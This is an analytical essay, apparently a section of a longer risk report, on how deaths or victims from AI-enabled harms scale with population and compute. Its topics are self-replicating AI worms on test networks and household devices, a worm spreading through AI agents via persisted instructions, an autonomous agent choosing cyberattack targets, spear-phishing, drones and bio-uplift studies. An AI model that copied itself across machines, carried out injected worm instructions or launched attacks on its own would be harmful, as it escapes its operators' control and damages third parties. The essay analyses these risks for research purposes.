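For example, suppose that five captured GPU machines support 20 active copies each, and that each copy takes over one machine every five days. The worm gains 20 machines a day, or about 600 in a month, whether the network has 20,000 vulnerable machines or 40,000. If defenders shut it down after a month, b is close to 0. If the larger network has ten GPU machines and the worm captures them all, it gains 1,200 machines in that month and b is 1. If nobody shuts it down, the worm eventually reaches almost every vulnerable machine in either network, and b approaches 1 even with a fixed supply of compute.

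### A worm on a 33-machine network

AI models once lacked the skill to replicate reliably, even when hosts and compute were available. Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks related to self-replication. The models did well at obtaining compute but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep access. On another test, the success rate for end-to-end replication later rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

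Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested whether a much smaller model could drive a worm. They used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on a single GPU. They released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, and let it run for seven days without human direction. They repeated the experiment 15 times.

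| Stage | Average number of machines | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified a weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Worm launched a copy of itself | 20.4 | 61.8% |

Only 44% of individual attempts to gain control succeeded. The worm made up for this because copies on different machines kept retrying targets where earlier attempts had failed. The longest chains reached seven generations of copies.

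Three machines on the network had flaws that became public only after the developers had finished training the model. The worm used public information about the flaws to gain control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching a single flaw may therefore protect a machine less well than it did in 2001, because the worm can look for others, including new ones.

In the main runs, the researchers supplied the worm's reasoning from a shared pool, because they had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once. Only five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines, and they did none of the reasoning, so these runs did not test whether the worm could run on stolen compute. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm set up its model and launched a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting with a single GPU machine may spread more slowly than in the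 main runs, since that machine could become a bottleneck.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how severe the bottleneck might be. About 15% of the machines on the network had GPUs. If a worm captures machines at random and gets its model working on 68.8% of those with GPUs, it must capture about ten machines to gain one more that can run its model. On a network where only 1% of machines have suitable GPUs, it must capture about 145. If defenders disconnect each GPU machine before it has helped to capture that many, the worm loses compute faster than it gains it. A worm that can find and target GPU machines would need fewer captures.

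Guan and colleagues stress that stolen compute reduces the attacker's cost for each new infection to zero. But free compute can still be scarce. The number of infected machines in their runs grew roughly linearly before slowing near the limit of the network. A fixed supply of compute could produce this pattern, as in the formula above, but so could a steady sequence of slow, difficult attacks, and we can't tell from the experiment which one did.

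The 15 runs also don't measure b, because the network was the same size each time. Measuring b would require runs on larger networks, some with proportionally more GPU machines and some with the same five. If compute limits its spread, the worm should infect more machines within a week only on the networks with more GPU machines.

### Cheap devices as hosts

The GPU bottleneck would matter less if a worm could run its model on ordinary household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who studied this possibility at the AI company Anthropic, expect that small models may be able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes within months.

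One of their experiments tested whether a model could run on such hardware. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, each costing about $55 and with 4 GB of memory (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The model worked, but produced only 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take about 43 minutes.

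To test spread, Zhou and Freeman planted a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Using GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. The model that ran on the TV boxes was therefore too weak to complete the replication test. Zhou and Freeman write that they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Based on past rates of improvement, they expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

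Small models may also improve as they spread. In a test where each copy left notes for its successors, the first generation completed the setup task 45% of the time, and the best later generation completed it 84% of the time. If each copy produced 0.6 new copies on average at the lower success rate, it would produce about 1.1 at the higher one, other things being equal, so an outbreak that would have died out could keep growing.

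Each captured host adds a little compute, so capacity grows in proportion to the number of hosts. If a model needs 15 TV boxes to run, a million captured boxes can run at most about 67,000 copies, and two million can run about 133,000. The number of running copies can therefore have a b of 1 even though compute limits it.

A worm would have to share a device's memory with the device's normal work. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tried a 1-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with 4 GB of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second, over 30 times faster than the model on Anthropic's TV boxes, but it passed only six of eight simple checks and tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list. Saxton's script blocked a 4-billion-parameter version because it would have left too little memory for the computer's normal work. This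 was one evening's test of one device, but it illustrates the trade-off between speed, ability and how many devices can host the model.

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. The table compares an assumed doubling time of three days with the early growth of Code Red and Slammer, and shows how long each would take to reach a million machines if growth never slowed.

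| Worm | Doubling time | Time from 1 machine to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 12 hours |
| AI worm on small devices (assumed) | 3 days | 60 days |

Such slow growth gives people time to respond. If manufacturers and network operators stopped the worm after 30 days, it would have infected about 1,000 devices, whether a million or 100 million were vulnerable, so b would be near 0. This assumes that setting up the model accounts for most of the time each infection takes and that, unlike with Code Red, having more vulnerable devices does not speed up the worm's search.

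If no one could stop such a worm, the number of vulnerable devices would eventually determine the toll. Zhou and Freeman think it would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that people should prepare for "a world where they are here to stay".

### A projection for 40,000 AI agents

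A worm can avoid the compute problem by spreading among AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Each agent already has access to a model, which the worm can use for its own reasoning. But if the model runs on a company's servers, the company may be able to detect the worm and cut off its access.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of spread among agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source system with more than 40,000 active installations. In 2,250 trials on an isolated testbed with five different models, 63% of infections succeeded, meaning the agent kept the worm's instructions after a restart, carried them out and passed them on. The success rate was 84% for the most compliant model and 40% for the most resistant.

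They then projected what could happen to 40,000 agents. This was a calculation, and no worm infected that many. It assumes that each infected agent meets five others per cycle of interaction, that any agent can meet any other, and that owners clean up a share γ of the infected agents in each cycle. Cleaned agents can catch the worm again. If q is the success rate of an infection, the number infected settles at

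I* = N × (1 − γc/βc)

where βc = ln(1 + 5q) and γc = −ln(1 − γ).

For the most resistant model, q is 0.40, so βc is about 1.10. If owners clean up 5% of infections per cycle, γc is about 0.05, and 95% of agents, or about 38,000, are infected at any time. If they clean up half, this falls to 37%, or about 15,000. For the most compliant model, the same change lowers the infected share from 97% to 58%.

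N, the number of agents, appears in the formula only as a multiplier, so doubling it doubles the number infected. The projection therefore assumes that b is 1 and can't provide evidence that it is.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that any agent can meet any other. If the agents instead belonged to closed groups of six, each would still have five contacts, as in the projection. But a worm that started with one agent could reach only the other five in its group, so it would infect at most six agents instead of about 38,000.

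Most real groups have some links between them. As with the islands linked by boats, the worm can spread through much of the system only if each infected group infects more than one other on average. Otherwise, adding more groups does not raise the toll.

Models that assume uniform mixing can also underestimate how fast a worm spreads. OpenClaw agents share public channels and a marketplace for add-ons, so one infected agent in a popular channel may reach hundreds of others. But the operator of a channel or marketplace can block the worm for many agents at once.

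The assumption of steady cleanup is also doubtful. Owners who remove 5% of infections per cycle when few people know about the worm would probably act faster once thousands of agents had caught it. In the projection for the most compliant model, the worm nears its maximum spread within seven or eight cycles, which could involve chains of more than five infections, the longest Zhang and colleagues tested. When agents had to pass on the worm's instructions in their own words, the instructions became vaguer, and the average chain was only three infections long.

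Zhang and colleagues found that an existing option to isolate an agent from the rest of its machine stopped the worm completely. But none of the public configurations they examined had the critical protections switched on. So the population at risk depends on default settings as well as the number of agents.

### Defences missing from the tests

The test networks were much easier to attack than many real ones. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Saxton reports that Zhou and Freeman themselves treat the results as an upper bound because of the missing login.

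Guan and colleagues' network had logins and a variety of weaknesses, but every machine had at least one weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. On a better-protected network, the worm would spend much of its time on machines it couldn't infect. Suppose that when every machine is vulnerable, a copy infects ten machines before someone removes it. If only one machine in 20 is vulnerable and the others take just as long to test, the same copy infects an average of 0.5 machines, so the worm dies out however large the network is.

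Large model files are another obstacle. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet. A 26-billion-parameter model takes up at least 13 GB when compressed to four bits per parameter, as Saxton did with the smaller model. Copying 13 GB at 10 megabits per second takes nearly three hours. That is short compared with a doubling time of days, so the file size would slow the worm but not necessarily stop it.

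The worm's copying and heavy use of processors might make it easier to notice. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have hidden their worm, and no security team was looking for it, so the experiment does not show how long a worm could escape detection. Companies that monitor their networks would have a good chance of spotting unusual transfers, but few people monitor a TV box.

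These objections are strong reasons to doubt that today's small models could infect millions of devices. They are weaker reasons to doubt that future models could, because most of the failed takeovers in Guan and colleagues' runs came from errors in the code the model wrote, and better models make fewer such errors. Security, monitoring and a shortage of suitable machines would still limit a more capable worm.

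### From infected machines to deaths

The best-known estimates of damage from worms are financial. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimate that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion in economic damage and the NotPetya worm about $10 billion. An accidental kill switch halted WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, although it spread further. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of these attacks could have caused around $100 billion in damage.

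Their report is about AI that helps people build worms, not AI that copies itself. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents per wave. Respondents considered a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the kind of powerful exploit that WannaCry and NotPetya used. Their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high as in a scenario with no further AI progress. Expected damage from all such worms was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars.

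Halstead and Righetti warn that these figures are only rough guides because the survey had so few respondents. The survey also predates Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected this in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

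These sums measure financial losses, not deaths. A worm that closes factories can cost billions of dollars without killing anyone, and a far less costly one may kill patients by disabling a few hospital systems. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Researchers who later examined hospital records found no increase in deaths, although deaths are a crude measure of harm to patients.

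A simple model can relate infected machines to deaths. Let P be the number of people who rely on M machines, such as those that run hospitals, and let I be the number of infected machines. If each machine serves P/M people, and a share r of the people whose machine fails die, then

D = r × I × P/M

Suppose that M grows as P^x and I grows as M^y. The elasticity of deaths with respect to the number of people is then

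b = 1 − x + xy

If hospitals add computers in proportion to the people they serve, x is 1. In that case, y and b are both 1 if a worm infects a fixed share of the computers, and both 0 if engineers always stop it after it has infected a fixed number. If a larger population relies on the same machines as before, x is 0 and b is 1, because each failure affects more people.

In this model, the number of infected computers can also be a misleading measure of harm. If hospitals double the number of computers per patient and a worm infects the same share of them, the number infected (I) doubles, but each computer serves half as many patients, so deaths stay the same. Deaths rise only if hospitals come to depend more on their computers, which increases r.

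If the infected machines themselves cause harm, for example by running AI agents that carry out further attacks, then more machines mean more capacity to attack. The death toll can then rise even if the number of people and their dependence on computers stay the same.

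## AI harms limited by compute, machines and supply

AI can do more harm as computing power grows, even if it never copies itself. A criminal can rent a thousand AI agents and give them work that would once have taken a thousand accomplices. The need for human labour has limited many harms, because a fraudster can talk to only a few victims at once and a drone pilot usually steers one drone at a time.

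Larger populations tend to supply more labour, as they did in the age of mass armies. If AI does the work, attackers' capacity can grow with compute, which is growing far faster than the population. But attackers still need other things, such as bank accounts to receive stolen money or drones to carry explosives, and a shortage of these may limit the harm before compute does.

### The smallest of several limits

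When a harm consists of many separate acts, such as scam calls or drone strikes, several limits determine the attacker's capacity, K:

K = h × min(C/c, M, R, A, B/p)

where h is the average number of people each act harms and "min" means the smallest of the quantities in brackets:

- C/c is the compute available to the attacker divided by the compute each act takes.
- M is the number of acts that the available machines, such as phone lines or drones, can carry out.
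- R is the number of acts for which the attacker has enough materials, such as explosives.
- A is the number of acts for which the attacker has access, for example a victim's phone number or an unguarded login.
- B/p is the attacker's money divided by the price of each act.

Suppose a fraud gang has enough compute for a million phone calls a month, enough money for 500,000, phone numbers for 400,000 people and phone lines for 300,000 calls. If one call in 100 succeeds, the gang can defraud 3,000 people a month. Doubling its compute would add no victims, while doubling its phone lines would add 1,000 before the gang ran out of numbers to call.

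The toll elasticity, b, depends on which limit is the smallest. While the gang is short of phone lines, a larger population adds no victims, so b is 0. Once it is short of phone numbers to call, doubling the population about doubles the supply of numbers, so b is 1. Where people still do part of the work, their hours are another limit to include in the formula.

### Growth of compute and of population

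The research group Epoch AI tracks sales of AI chips. Its researchers Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, because newer chips run them more efficiently. According to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, this capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

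World population is growing by 0.83% in 2026 and reached about 8.30 billion in July, according to the UN figures in StatisticsTimes' *World population*.

| Quantity | Growth in a year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 0.83% | 84 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |

At these rates, quarterly chip sales grow by the same percentage in about three days as world population does in a year. The population will probably never double again. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, 26% above its 2024 level. The computing power of new chips grows by 26% in about three months.

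Such fast growth may not last. The rate has already fallen from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. But even at only 20% a year, compute would grow more than 20 times as fast as population.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many hours of work AI agents could do on the chips that manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. They estimated the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component, then multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Running day and night, agents using today's most capable models could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the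 United States. With a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

If criminals controlled a thousandth of the compute in the lower estimate, they would have the equivalent of 140,000 full-time accomplices. This figure reflects only the hours the agents could work, not how well they would do the work. Delays in building data centres could also leave some of the chips idle.

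An attacker's compute grows as fast as the world's only if the attacker's share stays the same. Since 2022, about 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Much of the world's AI compute belongs to companies that can monitor their customers and close accounts. Attackers can avoid this monitoring by running open-weight models on other hardware, but the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

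The cost of each act is also falling. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that found these prices are falling faster than those of any earlier transformative technology. The best models could still become more expensive for a while. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that demand from agents will probably cause a shortage that raises the price of the most capable models and pushes ordinary users towards smaller ones. A criminal who needed a leading model might then be able to afford fewer attacks even as the world's compute grew, though small models soon catch up with today's best.

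If compute outgrows everything else, it eventually stops being the tightest limit. Suppose the fraud gang starts with enough compute for 100,000 calls a month and enough phone lines for 300,000. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its phone lines by 10%, phone lines will become the tighter limit within two years.

### Herley's distinction between attacks

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, uses the economics of online crime to explain why most people escape it even though many take few precautions. Two billion people were online when Herley wrote the paper. Even two million attackers would each have had a thousand users to attack, so most users could not have faced a persistent attacker of their own.

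Herley divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. Doubling the number of people targeted in a scalable attack adds very little to its cost. Computer worms are scalable, and so are mass phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords. The cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to the number of targets because each one takes effort. Spear-phishing is non-scalable because the attacker researches each victim before writing the message. Some frauds combine the two. The "Nigerian prince" scam starts with a mass email, but the fraudster then has to persuade each person who replies.

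Scalable attacks reach far more people but are easy to notice, which alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals. In the earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argued that attackers who have to work on each target need targets worth more than average, and that this value has to be visible and concentrated in a few people.

Finding these targets is difficult. Suppose a scam costs $100 of labour per attempt and brings in $2,000 when it works, so it breaks even if one attempt in 20 succeeds. If it would work on only one person in 10,000, the scammer has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among likely victims as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites figures showing that mammograms flag women with breast cancer about 14.5 times as often as women without it.

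A scammer who demands stronger evidence before attacking will miss most of the people who would have fallen for the scam. In one of Herley's examples, the scammer attacks only people with a trait that is 10,000 times as common among likely victims as among others, and so finds fewer than 1% of the likely victims.

AI can change this calculation by making each attempt cheaper. If p is the cost of an attempt, v is the value of a successful one, and d is the share of people it would work on, the sign must be at least p/(v × d) times as common among likely victims as in the whole population. The table keeps v at $2,000 and d at one in 10,000.

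| Cost per attempt (p) | Success rate needed to break even | How many times as common the sign must be |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| $10 | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| $1 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| $0.20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

At $1 per attempt, the scammer can use a weaker sign than a mammogram. Below 20 cents, the scammer doesn't need a sign at all and can profit by trying everyone. The number of victims then depends on how many people the scammer can reach, and b is 1. (The toll here is the number of people defrauded, not the number killed.)

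AI can also make each attempt more likely to succeed. Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested personalised emails on 101 people. Of those who received emails researched and written entirely by AI, 54% clicked the link. The click rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for generic phishing emails. Someone who clicks a link has not yet lost money, but the experiment suggests that software can do the research that made spear-phishing non-scalable.

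### AI-assisted intrusions in 2025 and 2026

Hackers have used AI to attack many organisations with little labour. One campaign, which Amazon reported in February 2026, broke into more than 600 corporate firewalls across 55 countries in 39 days, or about 15 a day. Frank on Fraud's *Hacker With No Skills Used AI To Break Into 600 Companies* attributes the campaign to a single hacker who could not write code.

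Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the campaign's attackers broke into weakly protected firewalls and moved on when they met stronger security. Once inside a network, they mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. AI had made it easy to try one firewall after another, so the number of weak firewalls mattered more than the attackers' skill. The toll of such a campaign could grow with the number of weakly protected companies but hardly change with the number of well-protected ones.

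In another case, a hacker with little expertise used two AI coding agents to compromise 14 companies. The hacker accidentally left the full logs on a compromised server, which contain more than 1,000 sessions with AI agents, according to it-daily's *How a Non-Expert Hacker Compromised 14 Companies Using Claude and Codex*. That is an average of more than 70 sessions per compromised company, although some may have been part of failed attacks. In Herley's terms, the attack was still non-scalable because each victim took effort, but compute supplied most of that effort.

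If people still do part of the work, the time they have limits how much AI can help. TheBlaze's *AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting sophisticated cyberattack* reports Anthropic's finding that hackers, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical operations in a campaign. If the remaining 10–20% took a similar share of the time, each hacker could handle at most five to ten times as many targets as before, however much compute was available. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that in the later JadePuffer attack, a single hacker used agents to write exploit code, steal data and negotiate the ransom with the victim. As people hand over more of these steps, the maximum number of targets per hacker rises.

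An agent can also choose its own targets. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes the log of an agent that a human had prompted only once. The agent abandoned one product after noting that few copies were in use and probably none could be exploited. It then compared how widely organisations had deployed ten families of software and looked for attacks that would work on more machines. Choosing targets this way makes widely used software more likely to be attacked, so the number of victims could grow faster than the number of machines running a product. In this case, ordinary security settings stopped the agent.

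Attacks on popular software can be scalable even when AI does expensive work first. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and used them to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Each working attack cost about $1,000. Firefox has more than 200 million users, so the cost per person would be negligible. The attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious webpage before their browsers received the fix. The model failed to repeat the result with Chrome.

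### From limited effort to limited victims

Growth in compute could quickly turn a harm limited by compute into one limited by population. Suppose AI agents contact people at random, starting with enough capacity to make one contact for every ten people within reach, and this capacity grows 4.6-fold a year. The saturation formula gives the share of people they contact at least once.

| Year | Contacts per reachable person | Share contacted at least once | b |
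|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 37% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 88% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 9.7 | Over 99.9% | 1.0 |

Over these three years, the number of people contacted grows more than tenfold, while world population grows by about 2.5%. Almost all of the increase comes from compute. After that, more compute reaches hardly anyone new, and population becomes the main limit. The attackers could still raise the toll by making each contact more persuasive or by contacting the same people again.

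The table assumes that nothing else runs short, which is doubtful for many crimes. Herley argues that the hardest step for criminals who steal bank passwords is turning them into money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, who receive the stolen money and pass it on in a form that banks cannot reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to fail. This explains why stolen passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

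A gang with 1,000 money mules who can each make two transfers can empty only about 2,000 accounts, even if its AI agents steal a million passwords. More compute wouldn't help unless the agents could also recruit mules. As with armies, a larger population might supply more recruits, so thefts could grow with population even though they aren't limited by the supply of passwords. Extortion is less dependent on mules, because ransomware gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, which victims cannot recover through a bank.

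Older figures also show that scalable crimes can reach millions of people without earning much from each. According to Herley, a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million. Criminals could buy access to a thousand compromised machines in rich countries for $100 to $180.

Epoch AI found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, although AI had become more capable. Three months is a short period, and a survey of adults would miss most attacks on companies, but the result is still evidence against the idea that tolls rise automatically with compute. Attackers may lack other resources they need, defences may have improved, or criminals may be slow to adopt new tools.

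### Russell's argument about autonomous weapons

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons could become cheap weapons of mass destruction. An army that wants to kill a million people with rifles has to recruit, feed and command a large number of soldiers. An autonomous weapon finds and attacks a target without a person steering it, so one person could launch a million of them. The attacker's capacity would then depend on how many weapons they could obtain.

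In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell described a drone the size of a tin of shoe polish that carries about three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million such drones. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would leave buildings standing, and an attacker could program them to kill only people of a certain sex, age or ethnic group.

Most of these figures are plausible. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves 67 cubic centimetres for each of a million drones, with no room for packaging. The drones would need three tonnes of explosive in total, a tiny fraction of the millions of tons of bombs used in the Second World War. But each drone would also need motors, a battery, a camera and a processor, and someone would have to manufacture all of them. A drone that small can fly for only minutes, so the container would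 have to arrive close to the victims.

Compute is unlikely to be the tightest limit on a drone attack. Recognising a person in a camera image takes far less computing power than running a large language model, and a cheap chip on the drone can do it. Training the recognition software takes more compute, but developers can then copy it to every drone. The death toll therefore depends less on the growth of data centres than on factories, money and transport.

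### Drone output and the operator

The war in Ukraine gives an idea of how many drones a country can make. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted attack drones that year, more than twice as many as in 2024, for about $2.6 billion, or a little under $600 each. Output was thus growing at a rate comparable to that of compute, while the country's population was not growing. Growth from a low base in wartime may not last, but it shows that a harm limited by factory output can also grow faster than population.

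At $600 each, a million drones would cost $600 million, which many states could afford but most terrorist groups could not. Chinese export controls can also limit drone manufacturing elsewhere, because Chinese companies dominate the production of motors, batteries and other parts for small drones.

Removing drones' human operators would matter less in a long war than one might conclude from Russell's argument. If Ukraine used 4.5 million drones evenly over a year, it would launch about 12,300 a day. If each crew flew ten a day, this would take about 1,230 crews, or a few thousand allowing for rest, training and losses. A country at war can find that many people, so it would run out of drones before it ran out of crews.

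The number of pilots would limit a sudden attack, since launching all 4.5 million drones at once would take 4.5 million pilots, several times the size of Ukraine's armed forces. Autonomous drones would remove this limit, so they could raise deaths in a single day far more than deaths in a year. A sudden attack also leaves defenders little time to adapt.

Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web shows the limits on a smaller attack of this kind. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian agents launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and damaged or destroyed bombers thousands of kilometres from the front. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the operation had used as many pilots as drones and had taken more than a year and a half to prepare. Autonomous drones could have replaced the pilots, but the agents would still have had to smuggle the drones into Russia and drive them to the bases, a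 constraint that falls under access (A) in the formula.

### Accuracy, range and countermeasures

AI can also make a fixed supply of drones deadlier. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British defence think tank RUSI, reported in 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. One cause was Russian jamming, which cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. Kateryna Bondar, of the American think tank CSIS, estimated the same year that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, because the drone no longer depends on that link.

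With 4.5 million drones, raising the success rate from 15% to 75% would increase successful strikes from 675,000 to about 3.4 million. A 100% success rate would add only another third. After that, the attacker would need more drones to make more successful strikes, even if compute kept growing for years.

Countermeasures keep the rate below that. Soldiers in Ukraine hang nets over roads, fire shotguns at drones and send other drones to intercept them. Some pilots avoid jamming by steering through a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone, but the cable adds weight and the drone still needs a pilot. Decoys and camouflage can also fool software that picks its own targets.

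Small attack drones usually fly 10 to 20 kilometres, so they threaten only people near the launch site. Larger drones can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, but they cost far more and a factory can make fewer of them. An attacker therefore has to choose between many short-range drones and fewer long-range ones, or find another way to carry the small ones.

The toll's elasticity, b, depends on how many drones arrive compared with the number of people they can reach. Suppose a million autonomous drones attack a city, three-quarters of them would each kill one person, and no two attack the same person. If everyone is outdoors, they kill 750,000 people whether the city has 3 million residents or 6 million, so b is 0. If an early warning leaves only one person in ten outdoors and the drones cannot enter buildings, they can reach 300,000 people in the smaller city and 600,000 in the larger. They can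 kill all of them, so the toll doubles with the population and b is 1. The warning saves at least 150,000 lives in either city, but it also makes the toll depend on population.

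## AI harms whose reach comes from pathogens, users, shared systems or intent

AI can contribute to a catastrophe without supplying the means that kill people. If a chatbot helps someone start an epidemic, the disease spreads from person to person regardless of how much compute or equipment the attacker had. A popular product can harm a small share of its users, and a fault in shared software can hit everyone who relies on it. A person or an AI determined to reach everyone could combine several methods.

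AI can change how often such events happen, how many people each one kills, or both. If λ is the average number of events per year and D is the average death toll per event, the expected number of deaths per year is λ × D. The toll elasticity, b, describes only how D responds to population.

### Pathogens

Suppose someone starts an epidemic with a reproduction number of 2 that kills 1% of the people it infects. If nobody slowed it down, it would kill about 66 million people in a world of 8.3 billion, according to the final-size equation. The toll would be the same whether the attacker had asked an AI model one question or a million. AI assistance makes the outbreak more likely, but contagion determines the toll, so b is about 1.

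AI could also change the toll itself, for example by helping someone design a more dangerous pathogen or helping scientists develop vaccines faster. If such changes have the same proportional effect in small and large populations, b stays at 1.

A larger population may also contain more people who would try to cause an outbreak. If the number of attempts and the death toll of each outbreak both grow in proportion to population, doubling the population quadruples the expected deaths per year. AI could increase the number of serious attempts even if the population stayed the same, by letting untrained people do what once took an expert.

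### Evidence on how much AI helps

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These estimates concern λ much more than D, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people and one that kills 66 million each count as one event.

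Controlled studies can measure how much AI helps, while the survey records opinions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. With AI models, they were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

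Laboratory work has proved harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in 2025, they worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. About half had only the internet, while the others could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

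So few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

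One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work takes practical skill, which people can't easily get from text. But wrong advice also contributed, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly on one planning step. Only 29 of them went on to use a choice and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been 41% instead of 21%.

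Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists argue that society should not rely on laboratory inexperience to prevent attacks.

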